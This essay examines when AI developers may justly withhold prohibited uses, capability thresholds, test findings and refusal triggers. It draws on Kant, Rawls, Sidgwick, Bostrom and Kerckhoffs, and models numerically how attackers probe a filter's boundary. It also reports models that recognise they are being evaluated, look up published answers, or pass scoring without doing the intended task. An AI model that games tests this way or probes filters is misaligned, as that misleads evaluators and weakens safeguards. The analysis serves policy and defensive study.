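Kant's test can give different results for secrets that look similar. Suppose a developer adopts this maxim: "We will not reveal exactly what makes our biology filter refuse a request, so that people who want weapons cannot evade it."

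If this maxim were announced, attackers would learn that there are hidden triggers, which they probably assumed already, but not what the triggers are, so the policy would still serve its purpose. Attackers would resent the policy, but they could hardly defend their complaint to other people, who all have a strong interest in not dying in an epidemic, as do most attackers.

Skerker (2018), in *A Two-Level Account of Executive Authority*, reaches a similar conclusion about police, military and intelligence work. Skerker argues that many kinds of security operations can survive disclosure in general terms, and that relatively few legitimate ones have to stay entirely secret. Skerker judges tactics by whether everyone affected would have rational grounds to consent to them, which requires, among other things, that the tactics be effective and proportionate.

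Under this last condition, refused biologists could accept hidden triggers in principle and still object that a filter blocks far too much harmless work for the protection it provides. The security maxim does not resolve that objection or justify hiding more than the trigger itself. Lazar thinks people must be able to learn which rules a system applied, so a scientist should at least be able to find out that a biology rule caused the refusal.

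Suppose the developer adopts a commercial maxim: "We will not reveal what our tests show this model can do, so that our rivals cannot catch up." This maxim also survives step 3. Rivals might guess from the announcement that the developer has something worth hiding, but they would still have to work out what it was.

Step 4 is harder. Competitors can accept each other's trade secrets because they all benefit from the practice. If the developer hides only a testing method, few people have grounds to resist. But it may be hiding a finding that its model could help someone make a weapon. The people at risk never agreed to give up that information to protect a company's lead, and it is hard to think of a reason why they should. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) grants that secrecy is an understandable business strategy for technology companies, but says it "devastates our ability to understand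 the social world" they are creating.

Kant's ethics may support treating secrecy for security and secrecy for commercial gain differently. Formosa argues that, on the best reading of Kant, a lie can be permissible when it protects someone's rights against an attacker, but never for mere material gain. Withholding a fact is usually less serious than lying, so it doesn't follow that ordinary trade secrets are wrong. But the argument does suggest that a developer can't defend the commercial maxim with the moral reasons that support the security maxim. The commercial maxim passes Kant's test only where outsiders can still judge the danger without the missing details.

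The third maxim is evasive: "We will not reveal what our tests show this model can do, so that regulators do not act." Saying it aloud would defeat its purpose almost at once, because a regulator who heard it would demand the results, or would assume the worst and act without them. Unlike the gangsters who leave town, the regulator has good grounds for reacting, because its job is to protect people from dangerous capabilities. The public would have the same grounds for objecting, so the maxim fails at both steps.

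A powerful enough developer might get away with announcing the maxim anyway, if the regulator was too weak to respond. The maxim would then pass step 3 but fail step 4.

The developer could object that its regulators are incompetent and would panic and ban a useful model. This argument has some force, since someone who hides dissidents' names from the secret police does nothing wrong, even though publication could defeat their purpose too. But the secret police have no justifiable grounds for acting on those names. The developer would have to show that the same was true of its regulator, and it would be asking everyone to take its word for this while withholding the evidence that might prove it wrong. If it merely expects a bad decision, it can publish the finding and argue against the decision.

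### How general a maxim may be

The main difficulty with Kant's test is that the result can depend on how someone words the maxim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a police operation against the mafia. "Raid the mafia on Tuesday, to catch them by surprise" fails the test because the gangsters would all hide on Tuesday, but "Raid criminal gangs without warning, to catch them by surprise" passes. Both maxims describe the same raid, and the wording doesn't change whether it is just.

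The test can also be too easy to pass. The encyclopedia describes hypothetical courts that aim at peace but let people believe they aim at justice, because people then accept verdicts more readily. Publishing this maxim could defeat its purpose. A more general version, that institutions may let people mistake one legitimate goal for another when this works best, could be published without that effect. Similarly, a developer could replace the evasive maxim with "We withhold information when releasing it would do more harm than good." Hardly anyone would object to that, and it could be used to justify withholding almost anything. Since Kant does not say how general a maxim should be, a clever enough writer could apparently word any policy so that it passes.

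*The Affirmative Principle of Publicity* replies that the mafia example is unfair because it includes the date. Kant's maxims about annexation and alliances don't specify timing, and a general announcement that raids were coming might even make the mafia more cautious. This seems right, but it deals only with maxims that are too specific, and Luban's condition also deals with those. The Tuesday maxim fails only because criminals would exploit it, and that kind of failure is not evidence of injustice.

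Maxims that are too general are more dangerous, because they let real wrongs pass the test. The best reply is to describe the policy at the level of detail that guides the decision. The maxim can leave out a detail if changing it would not change the reason for acting. The police could move their raid to Thursday, and a developer could reword a trigger, without changing their policies. The maxim has to include any purpose the decision depends on, so if a company has several purposes for secrecy, it should include each one without which the company would have published.

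A developer's behaviour gives some evidence of its purpose. A developer that hides a finding only from attackers has no reason to keep it from a regulator who can protect it. One that hides a finding from rivals should be willing to release it once they have caught up. If the developer still refuses in either case, its stated maxim is probably incomplete. The maxim "We withhold information when releasing it would do more harm than good" fits all of these behaviours, which is a good reason to reject it as a description of any of them.

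Kant hoped that anyone could apply the test immediately, by pure reason, but this reply requires more. Deciding which purposes matter takes evidence about the person or company concerned, and deciding whose resistance is justified takes some prior view of what people are entitled to. Two people who disagree about whether the public has a right to know a model's dangers will therefore disagree about the commercial maxim too, and applying Kant's test again will not settle their disagreement. They should still be able to agree about the evasive maxim, unless one of them thinks that regulators should not be protecting the public at all.

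## Rawls's requirement that citizens can know the rules and their reasons

Kant's test does little to settle disagreements about the public's right to know. John Rawls argued for a stronger requirement, that people in a just society actually know the principles behind their main institutions and can find out what justifies them. Rawls was writing about constitutions and economies, so it is debatable whether his requirement applies to a company's rules on biology requests.

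### Publicity as a condition on agreement

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, imagines people choosing the principles that will govern their society. They understand economics and psychology in general terms but do not know their own class, talents or values, so nobody can tailor the principles to their own advantage. Any principle they consider must meet five formal conditions: it must be general (naming no particular people), apply to everyone, be public, rank conflicting claims, and serve as the final court of appeal.

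For Rawls, publicity means that everyone will know as much about the principles as if they had agreed to them. It requires more than everyone following the principles. Suppose every household in a village quietly gives a tenth of its income to the poor, each believing it is the only one. They all follow the same principle, but a poor family cannot count on it, or complain when a neighbour stops giving. Rawls wants the people choosing principles to compare them as "publicly acknowledged and fully effective moral constitutions of social life".

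Rawls's publicity requirement counts against the principle of utility, under which a society should make its members as happy as possible on average. People might be happier believing in firm equal rights than believing that their rights can be overridden whenever that would raise average happiness. A utilitarian government could then teach rights and keep its real principle secret. Rawls does not allow this, and requires anyone who proposes the principle to accept the effects of everyone knowing it, including the damage to the self-esteem of people who must live worse so that others can live better.

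Rawls thinks publicity is a reasonable condition because the purpose of principles of justice is to settle the claims that people make on their institutions and on one another. He does not try to derive it from the meaning of the word "moral". He also accepts that its justification depends on the rest of his theory, and his critics have used this against him.

Rawls treats institutions as public systems of rules. Participants know what the rules demand of them and of others, and know that the others know it too. Rawls admits that actual institutions do not always work like this, and he allows part of an institution to have rules that only its own members know. Such rules must serve generally accepted ends and must not adversely affect anyone else. A developer's hidden refusal triggers serve an accepted end, since hardly anyone objects to preventing biological attacks, but they adversely affect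 biologists whose harmless work they block.

### The three levels and the principle of legitimacy

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) divides publicity into three levels. At the first, citizens accept the same principles of justice, know that others accept them, and know or reasonably believe that their main institutions satisfy them. At the second, citizens share the general beliefs that support the principles, such as beliefs about how people behave and how institutions work, based on common sense and uncontroversial science. At the third, the full justification for the principles is available to anyone who wants to study it, though Rawls does not expect most people to do so.

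A school vaccination requirement shows how the levels differ, though it is far more specific than anything Rawls had in mind. Parents may know that the school turns away unvaccinated children. They may or may not share the belief that the vaccine prevents outbreaks, and they may or may not be able to find out why the authorities put other children's safety above a parent's wishes. A government could be open about any one of these and secretive about the others.

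The first level covers compliance as well as the rule itself, but it does not require that everyone be able to watch everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a duty not to litter. People can judge whether the duty is working by learning how much littering goes on overall, without knowing what any particular neighbour does.

Rawls links this openness to legitimacy. Under his liberal principle of legitimacy, political power is fully proper only when officials exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, can reasonably be expected to accept. Their "common human reason" must be able to approve the principles and ideals behind the constitution. He adopts this standard because people in a free society will always disagree about religion and the good life, so a justification that depends on one faith cannot work for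 everyone.

Rawls expects unanimity to be rare and says that a reasonable constitution must let majorities decide, so the principle does not give each citizen a veto over each law. A law that lets companies keep certain safety information secret could therefore be legitimate even if many citizens disliked it. But it is much harder to see how free and equal citizens could endorse a standing power to restrict or endanger them for reasons they may never learn.

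### Rawls's reasons and the case of a secret threshold

Rawls argues that publicity supports people's self-respect, educates them as citizens, and lets institutions be stable without relying on illusions. We can test these reasons on a hypothetical developer that promises to strengthen its safeguards once its models reach a certain level of danger, but keeps that level secret. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not go this far, since they publish their main capability thresholds in words.

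Rawls argues that people find it hard to believe their aims are worth pursuing unless others respect those aims. A society shows this respect by openly arranging its institutions for everyone's benefit. He adds a duty of mutual respect, which includes being willing to explain the grounds of one's actions, "especially when the claims of others are overruled". A developer that sets a secret threshold overrules the claims of researchers, who lose access once a model passes it, and of the public, who live with weaker safeguards until then. If the developer tells them neither where the threshold is nor why it is there, it manages them without giving them the explanation it owes them.

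The offence to researchers is fairly small. Rawls was thinking of basic liberties and of people's prospects over a whole life, and a toxicologist whose question goes to a weaker model has not lost her standing as a citizen. The public has a stronger complaint, because the threshold affects people's chances of surviving a catastrophe. A good explanation would do much to restore respect in both cases, even if it left out some details.

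The argument from education is that people who grow up under public principles learn from them to think of themselves as free and equal citizens. A threshold for catastrophic misuse reflects a political judgement about how much danger a society should accept in return for a useful tool. OpenAI, for example, counts the death or grave injury of thousands of people as severe harm. Someone might reasonably think hundreds should be enough, but they can't challenge the figure without seeing it. If the threshold is secret, a company's staff make this judgement for everyone, and neither voters nor legislators learn to make it themselves.

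Rawls's point about justification applies here too, since it matters that people who want to read the threshold can, even if few would. A journalist or a biology teacher could read a public threshold and explain it to others. But a company policy is not a constitution, and keeping a threshold secret harms political education only to the extent that the threshold functions as public policy.

Stability is the most troubling of the three for a secretive developer. Rawls calls a conception of justice stable if people who live under it, and know that their institutions satisfy it, come to support it. He also hoped that a fully public society could do without ideology in Karl Marx's sense, meaning false beliefs that people need to go along with their institutions. A secret threshold encourages such beliefs. The public might support a developer because it assumes that safeguards will tighten as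 soon as a model can help a science graduate build a weapon. If the actual threshold is much higher, this support depends on a mistake that the developer has a strong incentive not to correct.

When Anthropic reworded its higher weapons threshold, outsiders could notice the change and argue about it because both wordings were public. Had the threshold been secret, people who had correctly guessed the old one would have continued to believe it applied after the change.

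A developer that says it has a threshold but will not disclose it does less harm than one that misleads people about it, because people know what they have not been told. They still have little reason for confidence. They might put up with the arrangement, but Rawls wanted people to support their institutions because they could see that those institutions were just.

### Whether a company's rules are part of the basic structure

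All of this assumes that the publicity condition applies to a private company. Rawls's principles govern what he calls the basic structure of society, the way its major institutions fit together into one scheme of cooperation. He gives parliaments, trials, markets and systems of property as examples of institutions, but does not discuss software companies' terms of service.

There is a good case that Rawls's publicity requirement does not apply to AI developers. Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, holds that principles of justice do not apply to the internal life of associations. A church does not have to elect its bishops, and a developer is an association too. It cannot imprison anyone, and dissatisfied customers can leave. Its rules may last a few months, whereas Rawls sought a charter for every generation. He also says that his principles do not cover allocating particular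 goods to particular people, and warns against assuming that such decisions are like the ones his principles do cover. Choosing which laboratories may use a model without its biology filter looks a lot like allocating particular goods.

Rawls singles out the basic structure because it shapes people's prospects in life, and the case for including developers is that their rules could do the same. If much scientific work comes to depend on a few companies' models, the rules on access will help to decide who can do science, much as professional licensing helps to decide who can practise medicine. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that developers already hold this kind of power because they write constitutions and guardrails that determine what people worldwide can say and obtain. Abiri describes this as public authority without the usual public authorisation. Rost (2026),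 in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives a more practical reason for treating developers' voluntary commitments as governance, which is that no other mechanism operates on the most capable systems.

Neither argument quite settles the matter. Abiri uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, to mean people's belief that power is rightful. Evidence that people resent rules they cannot understand is useful to a regulator, but it does not show that the rule-maker lacks the right to rule. Rost is closer to Rawls, requiring reasons that are accessible to the people a decision binds. But a mechanism can be the only one operating without being a major social institution, just as the only rules for a new sport may for a long time be those its equipment makers print on the box.

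Rawls explicitly leaves the ownership of means of production and unrestricted freedom of contract off his list of basic liberties, so a developer cannot avoid disclosure by claiming a basic right to sell on whatever terms it likes. A law that forced a company to publish its thresholds might be unwise, but it would not violate a liberty to which Rawls gives priority.

Rawls's treatment of the family suggests a position between the two. He counts the family as part of the basic structure but does not want principles of justice to govern its internal life. Instead, they constrain it from outside by protecting the equal rights of women and the basic rights of children. Developers could be treated similarly. Their rules would not have to meet the full publicity condition, but the laws constraining those rules would, and those laws would have to protect the people the rules put at risk. On this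 reading, the publicity condition applies directly to SB 53, because California enacted it. The condition also has more force for a safety framework required by statute than for the internal rules of a small company with many competitors.

The force of Rawls's requirement depends partly on whether people can avoid the rule. The vaccine scientist could get help from DeepSeek after another model refused. Someone who catches a disease that a model helped to create has no such alternative, and may never have used a model. Thresholds and capability findings mainly concern people who can't avoid the rule, so the case for publishing them is stronger than the case for publishing refusal triggers, which mostly burden users.

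Publishing a rule would not be enough to make it legitimate. Abiri discusses Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. Such procedures can make the exercise of power less arbitrary, but they do not justify a company having that power. Even if a developer published every threshold, finding and trigger, people would still be entitled to ask who put it in charge.

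### Esoteric morality

Some philosophers reject the ideal of publicity itself. Sidgwick defended secrecy in moral teaching as well as in actions. He thought it could be right to teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another, an idea now known as esoteric morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the reasoning through Sidgwick's comparison of celibacy with lying. It would be a disaster if everyone remained celibate, but a society can safely announce that anyone may do so, because most people will want to marry anyway. It cannot safely announce that people may lie when a lie would be useful, because their aversion to lying would fade and they would lie far too often. On this reasoning, someone who sees that a particular lie would do good should tell it and keep quiet about the permission.

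A developer who agreed with Sidgwick might say publicly that it helps nobody with dangerous pathogens but secretly make exceptions for a few trusted laboratories. It would worry that news of the exceptions would attract impostors and weaken a valuable taboo. This goes well beyond hiding what triggers a refusal, because it misleads people about the rule itself. OpenAI, by contrast, says openly that vetted users get more freedom.

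Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in a 2010 article on secrecy in consequentialism, the family of views on which only consequences ultimately determine what is right. They accept that there are strong reasons for openness in most circumstances. They argued against Brad Hooker, who holds that right and wrong depend on the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. According to Eggleston (2013) in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, they pointed out that Hooker's rules include a duty to prevent disasters. Hooker's own theory would therefore seem to require secrecy if it were the only way to prevent a disaster.

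Hooker replies in *Publicity in morality* that people teach moral rules to children, act on them, judge others by them, and appeal to them to justify what they have done. Moral rules must be suitable for all these uses, and secret rules are not. He also argues that judging every act by its results has an awkward consequence. Blaming and punishing are acts too, so it could be right to do something and equally right for everyone else to punish it. An employee who made one of the secret exceptions above could have done the right thing and still deserve to be sacked for it, at least in the sense that sacking them would have the best results.

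This reply does not refute De Lazari-Radek and Singer, who could accept its conclusion as uncomfortable but consistent. It does explain why secrecy is worse for some layers of a misuse rule than for others. A prohibition can guide only people who know about it, while a trigger operates on a user's request even if the user doesn't know the trigger exists.

Bernard Williams had a different objection. With the economist Amartya Sen, he called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residence of a colonial governor. The phrase suggests an official who runs other people's lives by principles he keeps from them. Even if he is right about what would make them happy, he has made himself their superior by deciding that they are not fit to hear his reasons. Luban thinks Sidgwick's position is worse than this, because Sidgwick also wanted to hide that anything was being hidden.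 A developer that openly withholds its triggers avoids Luban's complaint, but it avoids Williams's only if it is also willing to defend the secrecy to the people affected by it.

### Whether any theory could pass

Eggleston argues that philosophers should give up the publicity condition altogether. He distinguishes three versions. The weakest rules out any moral theory that could require everyone to stop believing it. A stronger version rules out any theory that could require anyone not to believe it. Rawls's version, the strongest, also requires that everyone be able to acknowledge the theory openly to everyone else. Eggleston argues against the weakest version because if it fails, the others do too.

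He first argues that the condition begs the question. Adopting a theory and teaching it to others are actions, and a consequentialist judges all actions by their results. Requiring a correct theory to be fit to teach openly assumes that the consequentialist is wrong about these actions. The condition is therefore a moral claim that needs its own defence, and it cannot serve as a neutral requirement for moral theories.

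The second argument is that almost no theory could pass the test. Suppose that someone can prevent a catastrophe only by pressing a button that also makes everyone stop believing in common-sense morality. Under common-sense morality, people should prevent catastrophes when they can do so with little sacrifice, so this person should press the button. Common-sense morality therefore fails the test, because it requires an act that would end all belief in it. Eggleston thinks that even Kant's ethics fails, because someone might have to choose between telling a lie and causing everyone to abandon Kant's ethics. A theory passes only if it puts its own survival above every other duty, including duties not to kill, and hardly anyone would want to hold such a theory.

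This argument is convincing as a point of logic. Eggleston concedes that such situations are unlikely to arise, but a requirement on all moral theories in all possible circumstances must hold in unlikely ones too. Rawls needs a much weaker requirement, because he is choosing principles for the institutions of a society in reasonably favourable conditions. He lets the choosers take into account general facts about human life, which do not include magic buttons. A constitution is public enough for his purposes if people can openly acknowledge it in any circumstances they are likely to meet.

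The charge of begging the question is more damaging. Rawls can answer that he never presented publicity as neutral, and that self-respect, education and stability are reasons in its favour. But a consequentialist may find the condition unreasonable, as Eggleston notes, or may agree that self-respect matters and weigh it against other goods. Someone who weighs it this way will value publicity highly but still give it up when enough lives are at stake. Misuse rules exist to prevent mass death, so that situation is much more likely to arise with them than with most public institutions.

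Eggleston also considers civic republicans, who might seem likely to agree with Williams. In Philip Pettit's version of their view, people are unfree when someone has arbitrary power over them, even if that person is kind and never uses it. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces the holder to follow the interests of those subject to it. Eggleston replies that secrecy might sometimes serve people's common interests, in which case republicans could not object to it. But Pettit's standard requires that something force the secret-keeper to serve those interests, and a benevolent secret-keeper whom nobody can check serves them by choice. A republican could accept hidden triggers only if somebody outside the company had the knowledge and power to correct them.

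*Putting the Philosopher in the Model* (2021), a chapter of the book *Secret Government*, raises a further criticism of full publicity. Kogelmann examines the demand that everyone in Rawls's ideal society have access to the whole case for its principles, in effect to *A Theory of Justice* itself, and finds deep trade-offs. Full publicity serves worthwhile ends, but it also changes how philosophers have to do political philosophy.

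If every reason for a misuse rule must be available to everyone, a rule-maker cannot rely on a reason that is too dangerous to publish. Suppose that a developer blocks questions about an ordinary laboratory technique because an unpublished experiment showed that the technique makes a certain virus easier to produce. Full publicity would require the developer either to reveal the experiment or to stop blocking the questions. A sensible person would probably do neither, and would accept that the public justification is incomplete.

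### Applying the levels to the four layers

Rawls's levels of publicity apply to a misuse rule only by analogy, because principles of justice are far more general than a ban on helping people make weapons. The analogy is still useful because the level a developer breaches depends on which of the four layers it withholds.

| Withheld layer | Known principles | Shared beliefs | Available justification |
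|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Breach | No direct breach | Breach, because nobody can assess the reasons for an unknown rule |
| Capability threshold | Breach | No direct breach | Breach, for the same reason |
| Capability finding | Partial breach: outsiders cannot check whether the developer applied its threshold | Breach | Partial breach: some of the evidence is missing |
| Refusal trigger | No breach if people know the restricted topics and the error rates | No breach | Partial breach if the reasons for the trigger are also secret |

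A secret prohibition is the simplest case, and developers rarely have a motive for one. Anthropic came close with the safeguard that silently gave worse answers to suspected competitors. The affected users did not know that the rule applied to them at all, rather than just missing one of its details, so they could not follow it or object to it.

A secret threshold violates the same level of Rawls's requirement, because the threshold sets how much danger the developer will accept before it strengthens its safeguards. Withholding indicative test scores like OpenAI's, by contrast, would mainly weaken the developer's justification for its claims about whether a model had reached the threshold.

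Capability findings fit the level of shared beliefs less neatly, because Rawls had general facts in mind and a test result for Astra or Fable 5 is a fact about one model. But the public's general beliefs about the dangers of AI depend on such results, and developers hold most of the results. If developers publish only the reassuring ones, people will form a general belief that the full evidence does not support.

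Publishing everything might not be enough either. Rawls wanted shared beliefs to rest on uncontroversial science, and specialists disagree about how much they can infer about real weapons from a score on a biology test. Rost adds that some recent models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. A developer could then release all its results without anyone, including the developer, knowing what the model can do.

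The exact refusal trigger is the easiest layer to keep secret without breaching any of the levels. As with littering, people can judge whether a filter works from overall figures for how much dangerous material it catches and how many harmless requests it blocks. OpenAI has published some such figures for Astra. If a developer withholds both the triggers and the error rates, it breaches the level of known principles, because outsiders then have no good reason to believe that the filter enforces the published rule and little else.

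Biologists whose requests are refused have a further claim under Rawls's proviso that hidden rules must not adversely affect outsiders. Publishing an error rate doesn't help a scientist who was wrongly refused. Abiri suggests substitutes for a full explanation of every decision: stable public principles on what a system will and will not do, short reasons in plain language when the consequences are serious, and a way to have someone review the decision. A developer could provide all of these without revealing the wording that triggers its filter.

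The developer can keep the details of the dangerous experiment secret and still give most people a fair idea of its reasons by saying what kind of risk it found, who assessed the evidence, and why it will not publish more. But the level of available justification requires that citizens be able to know the case for a rule as fully as the people who wrote it, and they could not while the details are secret. By Rawls's standard that is a defect in the rule, even if keeping the experiment secret is the right decision.

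## How publication could help an attacker, and when it would not

A developer has a good security reason to withhold the details of a dangerous experiment only if publishing them would help someone do harm. An attacker learns almost nothing from the fact that Anthropic forbids work on biological weapons, but could learn a lot from an exact description of the point at which its biology filter starts blocking requests.

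### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes. In a data hazard, the danger lies in specific facts, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an idea hazard, a general idea is enough, and sometimes just knowing that something is possible. Once the United States had exploded an atomic bomb, every other government knew that one could be built. An attention hazard can involve facts that are already public. An attacker has many methods to choose from, and experts who repeatedly voice concern about one of them may make the choice easier.

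Bostrom also sorts hazards by their effects. An enemy hazard strengthens an adversary. A competitiveness hazard strengthens a rival, for example by giving another firm access to a company's intellectual property.

Calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to keep it secret. Bostrom's catalogue does not weigh the harms of knowledge against its benefits, and he thinks the best response in many cases is to carry on as if the hazard did not exist.

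### What an attacker could learn

Suppose a developer announces that its new model is unusually good at one difficult step in growing viruses. The announcement contains no instructions, but an attacker who was choosing among several models and dozens of steps now knows which model to try first, and for which step. The announcement may also encourage people who had assumed the step was too hard for them.

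A broader finding reveals much less. Anthropic has stated that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks, without specifying which ones. That would surprise few people who follow AI. The UK government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, makes roughly the same distinction. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reveals that the best models are up to 90% better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments, but withholds the details of high-risk test tasks "to prevent misuse". In 2026, the institute also published its main findings on one named model, Claude Mythos Preview, including a significant improvement in multi-step simulated cyberattacks.

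Hiding a finding can draw attention to it. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may infer that it is valuable. He gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Similarly, a developer that publishes full biology results for its weaker models and then withholds them for a stronger one has more or less revealed the result.

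Publishing the exact trigger for a model's refusals would help an attacker in a different way, by shortening their search for a request that gets past the filter. Someone who wants dangerous help needs a request that is still useful to them but falls just inside what the filter allows. If they do not know where that boundary is, they have to find it by trial and error, and every attempt gives the developer another chance to notice them.

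### How publication spoils a test

Publishing test questions can do harm even if no attacker reads them. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published question may end up in the training data, and a model can then score well from memory. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping questions or answers private, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are government bodies including the British and American institutes.

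A model can also look up the answers during a test. In late 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its records of a test of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions. It caught GPT-5 three times, and an earlier OpenAI model once, using solutions posted online.

Leaked test questions make a model look more capable than it is. In a test of dangerous abilities, evaluators may then stop trusting high scores and dismiss a real warning. Leaks are worse in a test of refusals, because a model that has memorised which test requests to refuse will look safer than it is.

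Developers might also deliberately tune a model to a test they have seen. The UK body, then called the AI Safety Institute (2024), presumably had this in mind when it said it kept its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. The public has good reason to want an evaluator to keep its methods secret from the companies it tests.

Secrecy doesn't guarantee that a test is sound, though. CAISI uses a partly private version of a test in which models must exploit known software flaws. On several tasks, models passed the automatic scoring without exploiting the intended flaw. The public version's developers had meanwhile closed several such loopholes and explained how, and CAISI planned to adopt their changes. Private questions are harder to memorise, but fewer people can notice errors in them.

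### A simple model of detection

A simple illustrative model helps show when hiding a trigger is worthwhile. Its numbers do not describe any real filter.

A probe is a request that an attacker sends to locate the boundary. Suppose the developer detects each probe with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that one detection ends the attempt. An attacker who needs *n* probes stays undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose also that an attacker needs 1,000 probes if the trigger is secret, but only 50 if it is public.

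If *p* is 0.5%, the attacker has about a 0.7% chance of finishing undetected when the trigger is secret and about a 78% chance when it is public, even though the developer is equally likely to detect each probe in both cases.

| Chance of detecting each probe | Undetected after 1,000 probes | Undetected after 50 probes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 78% |
| 10% | Practically 0% | 0.5% |

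Secrecy makes little difference in the first and last rows. A developer that detects one probe in ten will catch nearly every attacker even if the trigger is public. If the developer detects almost no probes, it will catch almost nobody even with a secret trigger, and secrecy would only slow the attacker down, from 50 minutes to about 17 hours at one probe a minute. On the contractor platforms where Anthropic's biology filters and logging were off for almost a year, *p* was probably close to zero, so keeping the trigger secret would have achieved very little.

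Opening new accounts has a similar effect. Suppose the developer closes an account whenever it detects a probe, and the attacker opens another and continues with what they have learned. The expected number of detections is *n* times *p*. If *p* is 0.5%, the attacker loses an average of five accounts if the trigger is secret, and usually none if it is public. Replacing five accounts is a serious obstacle if each requires a verified identity, but a minor inconvenience if each requires only a new email address.

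Secrecy also protects less when there are many attackers. If 100 people each have an independent 0.7% chance of finding the boundary undetected, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of them will. Anyone who succeeds could then post the result for the others.

The model probably understates the value of secrecy because a thousand probes on the same subject look more suspicious together than separately. But it also overstates that value, since someone who can get the same help from an openly downloadable model doesn't need to probe a guarded one. In 2025, the AI Security Institute, citing external data, reported that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If the gap stays about that size, keeping a trigger secret helps keep a particular ability from attackers for only a limited time, unless the developers of open models remove that ability.

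### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy has a complete description of it. Only the key, a small piece of information that users can easily change, should have to stay secret. Kerckhoffs's principle became a basic rule of cryptography. Designs tend to leak, and people can replace a key much faster than a whole system. An open design also lets outside experts find mistakes before an enemy does.

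The principle suggests an objection to secret refusal triggers, which is that a filter that fails as soon as people understand it was already weak. The AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so determined experts can evidently get past safeguards without a published description. Secrecy may also give a developer false confidence and an excuse to put off improvements.

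The usual reply is that a filter judging open-ended language has nothing equivalent to a secret key. Someone who knows the full design of a typical modern cipher still has to guess which of at least 2^128 keys is in use, and knowing the design doesn't narrow the choice. A language filter makes its decisions using its rules and the numerical settings it acquired in training, so anyone who had all of these could predict them. A developer could call the settings the key, but replacing them at random, as it could a key, would change which harmless requests the filter blocks. Every decision the filter makes also reveals a little about its settings.

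This reply is convincing for exact triggers, but it does not cover every part of a safeguard. In programmes for vetted users, the users' login credentials do act something like a key. A developer should be able to explain how its vetting works without making the vetting useless. If impostors could pass just by knowing the criteria, the developer would need better checks.

Developers can also apply Kerckhoffs's principle when they test a safeguard, without publishing its design. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a draft guide from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. It advises developers to give their red teams, the people they ask to attack a system, at least as much information as a real attacker would have. It also advises them to state what the red team does not know about the safeguards, and to consider what might become public about how to get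 around them. A developer that follows this advice assumes its trigger may leak and finds out in advance how much damage that would do.

The comparison with ciphers depends on whether repairs last. Openness makes everyone safer in the long run if outsiders report a weakness and the developer permanently removes it. But if language filters have an endless supply of weaknesses, publishing each one helps attackers and repairing it achieves little. The AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as the other's. This suggests that developers can make real progress, though repairs can have side effects. Anthropic's new cyber filter, for example, flagged more harmless requests.

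### Evidence about actual misuse

There is little direct evidence on whether disclosure has raised or lowered misuse, and more would be hard to collect. Attackers rarely explain where they got their ideas. Developers often change their safeguards around the time they publish information about them, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Catastrophic attacks are so rare that several years without one would be weak evidence about the effects of either disclosure or secrecy.

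The clearest documented harm from publication is to tests. CAISI, for example, found that models were looking up published solutions. Some evidence also suggests that general warnings are compatible with better security. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute announced that its testers had broken some models' safeguards immediately with basic techniques, and that more sophisticated methods took only a couple of hours. By the end of 2025 it reported that the best safeguards had become much harder to break. The warning may not have contributed to this improvement, but it evidently did not prevent it.

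The case for secrecy rests mostly on reasoning about what an attacker could do with the information. Since a developer can publish later but cannot take back what it has published, it makes sense to withhold details that could be very harmful at first. That argument supports a delay with a review date, but not keeping everything secret indefinitely.

### Ranking the layers

| Layer, from highest security cost to lowest | What an attacker would gain | Security cost of publication |
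|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | A shorter search with less risk of detection | High for the exact boundary, low for broad topics and error rates |
| Capability finding | A better idea of which model and task to try | Low for general conclusions, high for details of a dangerous task |
| Capability threshold | A rough idea of which dangers worry the developer | Low |
| Prohibited use | Almost nothing | Close to zero |

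This ranking reflects what each layer usually contains, but some capability findings would be more dangerous to publish than any trigger. If a test showed that a model could design a specific new pathogen, the details would be a data hazard in Bostrom's sense. The developer could change a leaked trigger within days, but it could not undo the publication of those details.

A threshold can also become riskier to publish as it becomes more detailed. The phrase "significantly helps someone with a basic science degree" gives an attacker no useful information, but a full scenario explaining which steps that person would find hardest could serve as a plan. Developers can publish the short description without the scenario, as Google DeepMind does.

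### What developers and governments agree to withhold

The most detailed published norms come from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides information from biological tests into three tiers.

The first tier is for the public. It includes the research question, the general method, the models tested, the main findings, the study's limitations and an example question with hazardous details removed. The second tier is for trusted networks such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers. It includes complete threat scenarios, detailed methods and detailed interpretations of the results. The third tier is for the developer and others who need the information to make decisions, such as national security agencies. It includes specific vulnerabilities and private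 datasets. The Forum allows evaluators to share a vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it or after a set period, for example 12 months.

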